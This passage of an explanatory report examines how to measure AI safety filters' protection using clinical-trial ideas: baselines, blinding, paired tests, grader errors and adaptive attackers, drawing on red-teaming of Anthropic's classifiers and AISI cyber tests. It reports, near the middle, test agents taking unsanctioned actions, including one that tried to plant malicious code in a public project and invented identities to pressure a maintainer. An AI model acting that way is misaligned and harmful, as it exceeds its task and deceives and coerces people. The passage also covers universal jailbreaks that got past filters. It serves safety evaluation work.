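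Shadow mode also can't show whether a filter lowers harm by picking out harmful conversations or just by blocking many conversations. Suppose a filter blocks 60 percent of all conversations and lowers harm by 65 percent. Blocking 60 percent at random would lower harm by about 60 percent, as long as the blocked users stayed safe, so the filter's selection adds only about 5 percentage points. An evaluator who suspects this can add an arm that blocks conversations at random at the same rate.

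Removing the layer is the simplest option, but taking it away from people who are used to it differs from never having given it to them. ICH warns of this problem in trials that take patients off a drug. Some patients get worse because their bodies had adapted to the drug, which makes it look more useful than it was. Users of the health assistant may likewise have stopped double-checking doses because they trust the filter. If the risk rose to 130 per 100,000 in the first weeks after the filter was removed, the filter would seem to prevent 73 percent of harm instead of 65 percent.

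Varying the dose in a drug trial corresponds to varying a filter's threshold. Most classifiers give each text a score, and the operator sets the score at which the filter blocks it. If harm falls steadily as the setting gets stricter, this is evidence that the filter works, even without an arm where it is off. But if a strict and a lenient setting lead to equal harm, both may work equally well or neither may work at all. ICH therefore sees advantages in including a dose of zero, which here means an arm with the filter off.

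A fair comparison with a rival layer helps a customer choose between two products. A drug can look weak because the researchers gave too little of it, and a rival filter can look weak because the evaluator set its threshold too high. The choice of cases matters even more. ICH points out that a trial favors the new drug if many of its patients have already failed to respond to the old one. Developers can easily create the same bias by testing a new filter on attacks collected because they got past the old one. The old filter catches none of these attacks, so almost any replacement looks like an improvement.

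An external control comes from outside the trial, for example from hospital records of earlier patients. ICH restricts this design to cases where the treatment's effect is dramatic and the disease's course is highly predictable, because the design tends to overestimate the benefit of treatment. A company that compares its new assistant with last year's version is using an external control.

### Four baselines for the same filter

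Besides the kind of control, an evaluator has to choose which system to use as the baseline. The unguarded health assistant has had refusal training, so its risk of 100 per 100,000 already reflects one safeguard. Suppose a helpful-only version would have a risk of 350, and the company's current product, the refusal-trained assistant with a simple keyword filter, has a risk of 70 (both numbers are also invented). The risk of 35 with the new filter then gives four different results.

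| Baseline | Risk per 100,000 | Change with the new filter | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no filter | 350 | 315 fewer harms (−90 percent) | Refusal training and the filter together |
| Refusal-trained model, no filter | 100 | 65 fewer harms (−65 percent) | The filter, added to refusal training |
| Current product with keyword filter | 70 | 35 fewer harms (−50 percent) | Replacing the keyword filter |
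| No assistant, ordinary searching | 20 | 15 more harms (+75 percent) | Offering the guarded assistant at all |

The 90 percent reduction is a fair measure of everything the company has done to make its model safe, but it would overstate the filter's effect, because refusal training alone had already lowered the risk from 350 to 100. The baseline of 350 may also be unrealistic, since the company might never have released a helpful-only model.

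The comparison with the refusal-trained model isolates the filter's own contribution, and it is the one behind the preventable fraction of 65 percent.

An engineer deciding whether to replace the keyword filter needs the 50 percent figure. But a comparison with the current product does little to show whether the risk is acceptable, since the current product may be bad. It can also hide a slow decline in safety. If a company approves every new version that adds no more than 10 percent to the risk of the previous one, seven versions can nearly double the risk even though each passes the check. An expert quoted in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this gradual shift in the point of reference a "boiling frog" problem.

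The comparison with no AI is the hardest to define. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of how AI affects human performance, and found that their control groups varied widely. Some participants could use only a basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others had access to human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so even a group without AI has some technological help. For the health assistant, "ordinary searching" could mean reading a leaflet, phoning a pharmacist or typing the question into a search engine that puts an AI-written summary above the results.

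People in a control group may also use AI in secret. Another interviewee expects more cheating in these trials than in drug trials, because patients usually can't get hold of an experimental drug, while anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Suppose a quarter of the people in the health assistant's no-AI group secretly use a chatbot as risky as the unguarded assistant. The group's risk would be 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100, or 40 per 100,000, instead of 20. The guarded assistant, at 35, would then appear safer than searching, although it is more dangerous. The researchers suggested technical restrictions, such as limited laptops and blocked websites, and an amnesty after the study for participants who admit to cheating.

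A claim that "our safeguards reduce harm by 90 percent" means little unless readers know which system the safeguarded one was compared with. Publishing the risks for all four baselines would let readers calculate the reduction relevant to their own decision.

### A cyber test with the safeguards off

Some published tests have an unguarded arm but nothing to compare it with. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from its hardest range so far, a company network with strong security controls and no planted way in.

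*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on.

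AISI measured R₀, the unguarded risk, at 100 percent for both Astra models. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the rate might be lower on a correctly configured network. R₀ alone is not enough to calculate a preventable fraction, because AISI's results are consistent with OpenAI's safeguards stopping every attack (a fraction of 100 percent) or none (a fraction of zero).

Switching off the safeguards was still right for AISI's purpose of finding out what the models can do. A model that refuses to attack a network may look as harmless as one that is unable to. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, disabled the system-level safeguards of American closed models for the same reason when it compared them with the Chinese model Kimi K3.

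To measure protection, AISI would have to rerun the same models on the same range with the safeguards on. If GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in only 3 of 12 runs, the preventable fraction on this test would be 75 percent. The evaluator should also record the time and cost of each attack. According to Constantin, a typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A safeguard that forced an attacker to split the work into many innocent-looking requests might greatly increase both while the success rate stayed at 100 percent. Counting only successes would make that safeguard look useless, even though the delay could give defenders time to notice the attack.

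OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 percent. The share of requests the model does not refuse therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, a reduction of 79 percent.

The control in that comparison is Sol, an earlier model that differs from Astra in more than its willingness to refuse, so the result isn't a true preventable fraction. Sol could not break into AISI's network even with its safeguards off. A user attacking a similar network would have gained nothing from Sol even if it had agreed to every request, but might gain a lot from the few requests Astra accepts. The danger from the requests a model accepts can therefore grow even as it refuses more often. A better baseline would be Astra without its refusal training, but only OpenAI can provide that version.

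### Tests that could not have shown a difference

Sol's failures on the cyber range also mean that the range could not have shown whether a safeguard for Sol worked. A developer would have found no successful attacks with the safeguard on or off, whether it was excellent or broken, because there were none to prevent.

Assay sensitivity is ICH's term for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial that finds a difference between two treatments had this ability. If a trial finds no difference, either the treatments are equally good or the trial could not distinguish them, and the result alone doesn't show which.

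Tests of rare harms are especially prone to this problem. If an evaluator observes 1,000 conversations with the health assistant's filter and 1,000 without it, the expected number of harmful outcomes is 0.35 with the filter and 1 without it. About one time in four, neither set will contain a harmful outcome. The evaluator would be wrong to conclude from this that the filter is useless or that the assistant is safe without it.

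A finding of no difference is easiest to misread when a company compares two safety layers. Suppose the health assistant's operator tests its filter against a cheaper replacement and finds a risk of 35 per 100,000 with each. The two filters may work equally well, or the test questions may have been so harmless that the risk would have been the same with no filter. ICH's remedy is a trial with three arms, which here would be the current filter, the cheaper one and no filter.

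| No filter | Old filter | New filter | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 35 | Both filters work equally well |
| 100 | 35 | 100 | The new filter does not work |
| 35 | 35 | 35 | The test can't show whether either filter works |

Without the first column, the first and last rows look identical. The old filter is also useful because it shows whether the test can detect a filter that works. If the old filter does better than no filter and the new one doesn't, the evaluator can attribute the failure to the new filter rather than the test.

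When drug researchers cannot include an untreated group, the equivalent of an unguarded arm, they sometimes run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new treatment is at most a fixed margin worse than an established one. The margin must not exceed the smallest benefit that the established treatment reliably provides, or a treatment with no effect could pass. Suppose earlier tests showed that the old filter always prevents at least 50 harms per 100,000. The operator could then set a margin of 25, so that a new filter passes only if it keeps at least half of that benefit.

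This works only as long as the earlier tests still apply. ICH gives the example of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Hospitals have since adopted procedures that reopen blocked arteries, which may have changed how much the drugs help, so the old trials no longer provide a reliable margin. AI systems can change much faster. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who noticed that the same model had begun refusing many more requests while their team was still planning its study.

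If the health assistant's model changed in this way, its risk without a filter might fall from 100 to 30 per 100,000. The old filter might then lower it to 10, preventing only 20 harms per 100,000. A new filter that did nothing would pass, because its risk would be 20 per 100,000 higher than the old filter's, which is within the margin of 25.

A test can lose assay sensitivity in less obvious ways. ICH lists several in medicine, including patients who don't take their pills, patients who don't have the disease, and other treatments that leave little room for improvement. For a safety layer, the equivalents are a filter that a configuration error has disabled, prompts that aren't really dangerous, and other safeguards that stop the same attacks. Each of these makes a good filter and a bad one look more alike.

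The developer's incentive to fix these flaws depends on what it hopes to show. A sloppy test hides differences, which hurts a company trying to prove that its filter beats no filter but may help one trying to prove that a cheap filter is no worse than an expensive one. A claim that two layers perform equally well therefore needs more scrutiny than a claim that one of them is better.

The same caution applies to side effects. The operator might report that parents in both arms got their answers equally often, to show that its filter does not turn away worried parents. For drug side effects, ICH advises including a treatment known to cause the side effect in question. Here, that could be a deliberately overcautious filter. If even that filter blocks no parents in the test, the questions were too easy to reveal the problem.

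### Hiding which arm is which

Even a trial with a good control arm can give a distorted result if people know who is in it. Double-blind drug trials therefore keep both patients and researchers from knowing who receives the drug. According to ICH, patients who know they are taking a drug may report feeling better because they expect to, and researchers who know may examine patients differently or try harder to reach some of them for a follow-up interview.

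Unequal follow-up alone could make a useless filter appear to work. Suppose the health assistant's filter prevents no harm, so that 100 in every 100,000 people have a harmful outcome in both arms. Staff worry about users without the filter and follow up 90 percent of them, compared with 60 percent of users with it. They would then find 90 harmful outcomes per 100,000 people in the unguarded arm and 60 in the guarded one. If they compared these counts directly, the filter would appear to prevent a third of the harm.

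How well a trial can be blinded depends on the baseline. Paskov and colleagues report that blinding is often infeasible in trials that compare people with and without AI, because participants can easily tell whether they are talking to a chatbot. Their performance then reflects their expectations of the AI as well as its capabilities. Blinding is easier in a trial that compares the same assistant with and without a filter, because the two arms look identical until the filter blocks something.

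When the filter blocks an answer, the participant may guess that they are in the guarded group, much as a patient may recognize a drug by its side effects. Participants' reactions to a block are part of the filter's real-world effect, so an evaluator who wants to measure the total effect should not try to remove them. The evaluator can more easily control what participants are told at the start. If only the guarded group learns that a filter is checking the answers, its members may trust those answers more and verify them less, and the comparison would then measure the effect of the announcement as well as that of the filter.

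Even in tests without human participants, the graders who decide whether an answer is harmful may be able to tell which arm it came from. In Dai and Wang's test of safety rules for coding agents, the reviewers could tell which runs had the rules. A standard message such as "I can't help with that" also reveals the guarded arm. ICH recommends having a blinded evaluator assess outcomes even when the rest of the trial is open. For a filter, whoever runs the test could replace every refusal with the same neutral note before the graders see the transcripts. Where graders judge what a participant did next, such as the dose written down at the end of an exercise, they don't need to see the conversation.

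Graders' judgment can also be affected by knowing that there is no unguarded arm. ICH notes that in trials where every patient receives an active drug, researchers may tend to count borderline cases as successes. Graders who know that every answer has passed through some filter may likewise rate doubtful answers as safe, which would make a weak filter look more like a strong one.

### When an evaluator may withhold protection

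If the health assistant's filter works as well as the example assumes, withholding it from 100,000 conversations would lead to about 65 additional harmful outcomes. The decision to include an unguarded arm is therefore ethical as well as technical.

ICH considers a placebo generally inappropriate when an available treatment is known to prevent serious harm, such as death or irreversible damage. For less serious conditions, it considers a placebo acceptable even if participants may suffer some discomfort, provided that nobody pressures them and they know what treatments are available and what could happen if they delay treatment. By the same standard, a company should not switch off a proven filter against overdose advice for its ordinary users, but it could ask adult volunteers to do without a filter against something less serious, such as poor advice on treating a cold.

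Loosening the filter instead of removing it does not avoid the problem. When an effective treatment would prevent death or irreversible damage, ICH regards deliberately underdosing patients as no more ethical than giving them a placebo.

Consent also covers only the risks that people take for themselves. An adult who agrees to use an unguarded health assistant may ask it about medicine for a child, who hasn't consented. The possible victims of a cyberattack or a nerve agent can't be asked for consent. For harms like these, the unguarded arm belongs in an offline test, where scripted requests replace real users and experts judge the answers under secure conditions. Pharmacists, for example, can recognize a dangerous dose without anyone having to take it. The disadvantage is that this test measures dangerous answers, which are only a surrogate outcome for injuries.

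A simulated task with adult volunteers can fill part of this gap. A participant could read about an imaginary patient, consult the unguarded assistant and write down a dose, and a pharmacist could correct any mistake before the participant goes home. Researchers could then study how people respond to bad advice without anyone taking the wrong dose.

Even a test with no human participants can affect outsiders if an AI agent has internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests of seven models on two cyber ranges in July 2026. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

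In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI cataloged, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI stresses that incidents like these occurred in configurations with reduced safeguards, which do not reflect ordinary deployment. That difference matters for judging the risk to the public, but the agent still pressured a maintainer who had not agreed to take part in a test.

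The incident shows that evaluators need other protections when they remove the one they are studying. AISI has since decided to restrict internet access more tightly, monitor tests while they run, and design them assuming that a capable model may go beyond its task. An evaluator should apply such protections equally to both arms so that they don't bias the comparison. The incident does not show that the classifiers would have prevented any of what happened, since AISI had no runs with them on for comparison.

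When an unguarded arm would be too dangerous, ICH suggests several ways to change the design. One is the add-on trial, in which every patient receives the standard treatment and researchers randomly add either the new drug or a placebo. A company can do the same by keeping its existing safeguards on for everyone and adding the new layer for a randomly chosen half of users. Nobody loses any protection, but the trial measures only what the new layer adds to the existing safeguards.

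Another option is early escape, in which researchers move patients to an effective treatment as soon as they get worse. In a trial of the health assistant, a pharmacist could watch the unguarded conversations and step in when the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, and researchers would count the interventions. If the pharmacist caught nine out of ten dangerous cases in time, withholding the filter from 100,000 conversations would lead to roughly 10 harmful outcomes instead of 100. That is fewer than the 35 with the filter, so participants would be safer than ordinary users. However, researchers would again be using interventions as a proxy for actual harm.

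An unguarded arm is much easier to justify before a filter has been shown to work than after. ICH advises researchers to randomize from the first studies of a treatment, before people come to believe that it works. When a company has just built its first filter, all its users are still unguarded, and nobody knows whether the filter will prevent more harm than it causes through wrongful blocks. If the company can't give it to everyone at once, the users who have to wait can serve as the control arm, and the trial takes no protection away from them.

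A smaller unguarded arm puts fewer people at risk, but if it is too small to give a useful result, it doesn't justify putting anyone at risk. ICH considers it irresponsible and unethical to run a study that has no realistic chance of credibly showing whether a treatment works. An evaluator who withholds the health assistant's filter from 1,000 real conversations can expect one harmful outcome and will learn almost nothing about how much harm the filter prevents.

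## Running the same test with and without the safety layer

In an offline test, evaluators send the same scripted prompts to the system with and without the safety layer and count the dangerous answers from each version. A trial with real users can't guarantee that both versions receive the same requests.

### From prompts to pairs

The evaluator should fix the list of prompts before seeing any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop prompts the filter handles badly as "unrealistic", or to keep adding attacks until the filter looks as good or as bad as they expected. The list should also stay private, because a test on public prompts can favor the wrong filter. The guard model that scored best in Young's test did far worse on new prompts than on public ones, while one of IBM's models scored only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

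Each prompt should go to both systems several times, because language models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested a small open model on 50 requests for malicious code, with a filter off and at two settings. The stricter setting replaced answers that a classifier rated at least 50 percent likely to be harmful, and the looser one replaced only those rated at least 80 percent likely. If both settings had filtered the same answers, the stricter one could not have let more harm through. Yet 44 percent of the requests (22 of 50) succeeded at the stricter setting and 38 percent (19 of 50) at the looser one, probably because the model wrote new answers for each run.

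If a filter only reads finished text, the evaluator can generate each answer once, without the filter, and then check whether the filter would have blocked it. This removes the noise from random differences between separately generated answers. The method doesn't work for layers that change what the model writes, such as added safety instructions, or for agents, where blocking one step changes all the later ones.

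The evaluator then shuffles the answers from both arms, hides which arm each came from, has every answer graded, and finally compares the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the operator of the health assistant writes 400 difficult dosing questions and gets these results (again invented, with one run per question for simplicity).

| | Guarded answer dangerous | Guarded answer safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
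| Unguarded answer dangerous | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| Unguarded answer safe | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Total | 8 | 392 | 400 |

The share of dangerous answers falls from 50 to 2 percent, so the preventable fraction on this test is 1 − 2/50, or 96 percent. In real use, the filter prevents 65 percent of harmful outcomes. The two figures can differ because the test questions are much more dangerous than ordinary ones, nobody rephrases them, and a dangerous answer doesn't always lead to an overdose.

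The pairs also show that on two questions only the guarded assistant gave a dangerous answer, which cannot be seen in the totals. The evaluator can read both transcripts for each question to find out whether this was chance or a fault in the filter. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guard models, uses only the pairs in which the two arms' results differ. Here it gives (194 − 2)²/(194 + 2), or 188, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5 percent level.

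If each question is run several times, the evaluator calculates the share of dangerous answers to each question in each arm, then averages these shares within each arm. Running one question ten times gives a better estimate for that question, but it can't replace testing ten different questions.

### Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known published comparisons of this kind. Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier on examples that a model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics (the "constitution"). The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

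The test prompts were all attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers combined these questions with many jailbreaking methods and removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Removing them improved the test's assay sensitivity, its ability to show a difference between the arms. For the main result they used a held-out set of 5,681 attempts, built with methods that were absent from the filters' training data. (Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the work, gives the number of prompts as 10,000.)

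The model tested without the classifiers was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its normal refusal training, so the comparison measures what the classifiers add to that training. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 86 percent without the classifiers to 4.4 percent with them.

These rates give two different percentages. The share of attempts that failed against the guarded system is 100 − 4.4, or 95.6 percent. The preventable fraction is 1 − 4.4/86, or 94.9 percent. The 2025 announcement used the first, stating that the system refused over 95 percent of attempts. Some of those attempts may have drawn a vague or garbled answer instead of a refusal, since the graders counted an attempt as successful only if the answer had enough harmful detail. Anthropic used the preventable fraction in its 2026 announcement of a newer version, which described the same result as blocking 95 percent of the attacks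 that might otherwise have bypassed Claude's safety training.

The two percentages are close only because the unguarded model let through so many attempts. If Claude had let through just 10 percent without the classifiers, a guarded rate of 4.4 percent would still mean that 95.6 percent of attempts failed, but the classifiers would have prevented only 56 percent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

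Sharma and colleagues also found that the classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7 percent. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic calls this increase not statistically significant, which would make sense if the two refusal rates came from separate groups of conversations. But a filter like this can add refusals and can almost never remove them. If both rates came from the same model answers, about 19 conversations changed from answered to refused and none changed in the other direction. In that case, there is strong evidence of a real increase, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points.

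The filters also affect some users more than the average suggests. A research chemist might notice them, though a student asking for help with an essay hardly would. In 1,000 real chemistry-related conversations, the model refused 3.6 percent by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. On a set of very difficult chemistry exam questions, the false-positive rate was 26 percent.

### How certain the 94.9 percent is

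The usual interval for a preventable fraction starts from the risk ratio. Success rates of 86 and 4.4 percent in 5,681 attempts correspond to about 4,886 and 250 successes. If the attempts are independent, the calculation is as follows.

Risk ratio = 4.4/86 = 0.051

Standard error of its logarithm = √(1/250 − 1/5,681 + 1/4,886 − 1/5,681) = 0.062

95 percent interval for the risk ratio = 0.051 × e^(±1.96 × 0.062) = 0.045 to 0.058

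The interval for the preventable fraction is therefore 94.2 to 95.5 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 250 successes in the guarded arm, so accounting for the pairing barely changes the result.

Sharma and colleagues also assumed independence when they calculated their error bars, but their 5,681 attempts are variations on only ten questions. If the classifiers are weak on one question, many of its variations will get through. Their separate test with human attackers suggests how much questions can differ. Only four reports contained a successful answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Ten different questions could have given a noticeably different result.

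Statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the results of prompts in the same cluster. With 568 prompts per question and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 29. The 5,681 attempts then carry as much information as 193 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 90 and 97 percent. With a correlation of 0.01, the interval would be 93 to 96 percent.

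Adding more variations of the same ten questions would hardly narrow the interval. With a correlation of 0.05, spreading the same number of attempts over 100 questions would give about as much information as 1,500 independent attempts.

The bootstrap is another way to get an accurate interval. A computer draws thousands of new samples from the results and recalculates the fraction each time. It has to draw whole questions, with all their variations, instead of single prompts. Young's bootstrap drew single prompts, so its intervals are too narrow if many of the prompts resemble each other. The same problem arises when many prompts share a jailbreaking method, because one new method can get all of them past a filter.

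### When the grader makes mistakes

Evaluators usually have a language model grade the answers because there are thousands of them. Sharma and colleagues first had a helpful-only model answer each question and used its answers to write a list of key points. For each test answer, one model turned any disguised text back into plain English, and another compared the answer with the list. An attempt counted as successful only if the answer wasn't a refusal, addressed the original question, and covered at least a quarter of the topics in the helpful-only answers, including two distinct harmful ones.

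Even a careful procedure makes mistakes, and they affect the two arms differently. Suppose that the grader of the health assistant's test has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that it flags 90 percent of the dangerous answers, and that it also wrongly flags 3 percent of the safe ones. The true rates are 50 percent without the filter and 2 percent with it. The grader would report:

Without the filter: 0.90 × 50 + 0.03 × 50 = 46.5 percent

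With the filter: 0.90 × 2 + 0.03 × 98 = 4.74 percent

The preventable fraction would appear to be 1 − 4.74/46.5, or 90 percent, instead of 96. Nearly all the distortion comes from the false alarms, because missing a tenth of the dangerous answers lowers both rates in the same proportion and doesn't change their ratio. False alarms add a roughly constant amount to each rate, which makes little difference to a rate of 50 percent but more than doubles a rate of 2 percent. The grader would flag 19 of 400 guarded answers, and about 12 of those would be safe. Even a perfect filter could not score above 94 percent with this grader.

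An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can recover the true rate in each arm:

True rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This is (4.74 − 3)/(90 − 3), or 2 percent, for the guarded arm and (46.5 − 3)/(90 − 3), or 50 percent, for the unguarded arm. If the grader is equally accurate in both arms, its sensitivity cancels out of the preventable fraction, which is 1 − (4.74 − 3)/(46.5 − 3), or 96 percent.

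The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the evaluator assumed a rate of 2 percent instead of 3, the corrected fraction would be 94 percent. At 4 percent it would be 98, and at 5 percent the corrected number of dangerous answers would be negative. Anthropic's result is also sensitive to this rate. If, for illustration, its grader wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe answers, the preventable fraction would rise from 94.9 to 96 percent.

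It is therefore worth having experts recheck every answer that the grader flags in the guarded arm, since there are few of them, and a random sample of the other answers from both arms. The sample should cover both because the grader may not be equally accurate in each. Dangerous answers that get past a filter are often well disguised, so an automatic grader is also more likely to miss them, which makes the filter look better than it is.

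The risk is greatest when the filter and the grader are the same program. Abdulkadir used one classifier for both and points out that any harmful answer it fails to recognize both passes the filter and escapes the count. The classifier can also count harmless answers as harmful. In that study, 98 percent of the jailbreak prompts succeeded without the filter and 90 percent with it, so the filter looks nearly useless. But the classifier scored each answer together with the prompt. If it counted attacks as successful at the same 50 percent threshold that the more sensitive filter setting used to block answers, then every attack still counted as successful at that setting was one where the filter had already replaced the answer with a refusal. The classifier would have been reacting to the prompt, and the 90 percent would not measure how many harmful answers reached the user.

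### Attackers who adapt

A test with fixed prompts usually overstates how well a filter protects against someone determined. A person whose prompt is blocked can rephrase it, learn which attempts come closest to getting through, and keep whatever works.

Repeated attempts would reduce the protection even if attackers learned nothing from their failures. If every attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, 36 percent of attackers would get through within ten attempts and 89 percent within 50. Without the classifiers, nearly all attackers would succeed within a few attempts. The preventable fraction would therefore fall from 95 percent per attempt to 64 percent per attacker after ten attempts and 11 percent after 50. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that blocks one version of a request will often block the next for the same reason. This slows attackers down,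 although they can also succeed sooner by learning from failed attempts.

Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 shows how results can change as attackers learn. For a week, anyone could try to get a version of Claude guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had found what Anthropic considers a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so their score on a fixed set of prompts would have stayed the same.

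Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. In normal operation, the company could also investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the classifiers when it finds a weakness. Both points are reasonable, so a test against classifiers that aren't updated can understate protection as well as overstate it.

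Before the demonstration, Sharma and colleagues had paid outsiders to attack an earlier prototype, which is known as red-teaming. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Graders compared the answers with those of an unguarded, or "helpful-only", model. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with at least half of the unguarded model's detail. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports scored well because of weaknesses in the grading, for example because very long answers gained points through length alone.

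The prototype was also far too strict for public use, since it refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on the later version, which Anthropic tested on the 5,681 fixed attempts. The thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and the very small increase in refusals are therefore results from two different systems.

Here the helpful-only model provided a standard for the answers, but nobody was paid to attack Claude without the classifiers, so there was no unguarded arm. The researchers partly filled this gap by replaying a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts on several versions of the system. About 16 percent succeeded on the helpful-only model, 14 percent on the refusal-trained model, and 0.5 percent with both classifiers. Compared with the refusal-trained model, the preventable fraction is 96 percent, close to the result on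 the fixed attempts, but the absolute reduction is much smaller (13.5 percentage points instead of 81.6).

Replaying the prompts turns them into another fixed test, which is not entirely fair because the red-teamers wrote them to get past a very strict filter. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the success rate was low even on the helpful-only model because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions. Without a filter, they would have asked more directly and got better answers. A fairer design would randomly assign red-teamers to the guarded or the unguarded system, give both groups the same time, rewards and feedback, and compare how many succeed in each.

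### What it means when nobody succeeds

If a test produces no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result called the rule of three. If none of the 400 guarded answers in the health assistant's test had been dangerous, the evaluator could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate on such questions is below 0.75 percent. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 35 per 100,000 would take about 8,600 trials without a failure.

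If a filter blocks all 5,000 variations of ten questions, the number of independent trials may be closer to ten than to 5,000. With ten trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent of questions.

The person is the natural unit for counting red-teaming results. None of the 183 participants succeeded, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 1.6 percent among similar people. In the public demonstration, which used a different version of the system, 4 of 339 participants (1.2 percent) got answers to all eight questions. A filter that stops 98 or 99 percent of skilled attackers can still fail if one successful attacker publishes the method.

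In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's newer classifiers by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers, as in 2025 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
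| One filter that reads answers together with requests | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

For the third system, red-teamers in the paid program found no universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The program's result therefore did not hold for more capable attackers.

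The final version's rate is 73 percent lower than the 2025 design's, but this is not a preventable fraction, because the comparison is with an older filter and not with an unguarded model. The rates also rest on 1 vulnerability in the final version and 13 in the 2025 design. A 95 percent interval for their ratio runs from less than 0.01 to about 1.8, so the red-teaming alone doesn't rule out that the new version is somewhat worse. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. The number of queries depends on how people work too, so an attacker who sends thousands of nearly identical requests makes a filter look safer by this measure.

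The reported drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version in shadow mode on live traffic for a month and found that it would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop from the original system, whose rate was 0.38 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues put the refusal rate of their own version of the 2025 design at 0.073 percent, which makes the drop 32 percent. Their red-teaming results come from that version, so it is the better comparison for anyone weighing refusals against robustness.

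### Whether the tested system is the one people use

A paired test measures the two systems that received the prompts. If the tested system with the safety layer differs from the product, the result may not apply to the product's users.

A dispute about election information illustrates the problem. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, described in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, including about one in three from Anthropic's Claude and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface, NPR reported in November 2026. The nonprofit says it got comparable results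 on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. People who ran a similar test in 2024 noted in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as public chatbots. If safeguards were off in part of the test, Claude's error rate would mix guarded and unguarded answers and be a poor measure of either. The nonprofit's reply, if correct, suggests that the missing safeguards made little difference to the answers. Sending the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, and recording which safeguards were active, would settle the matter.

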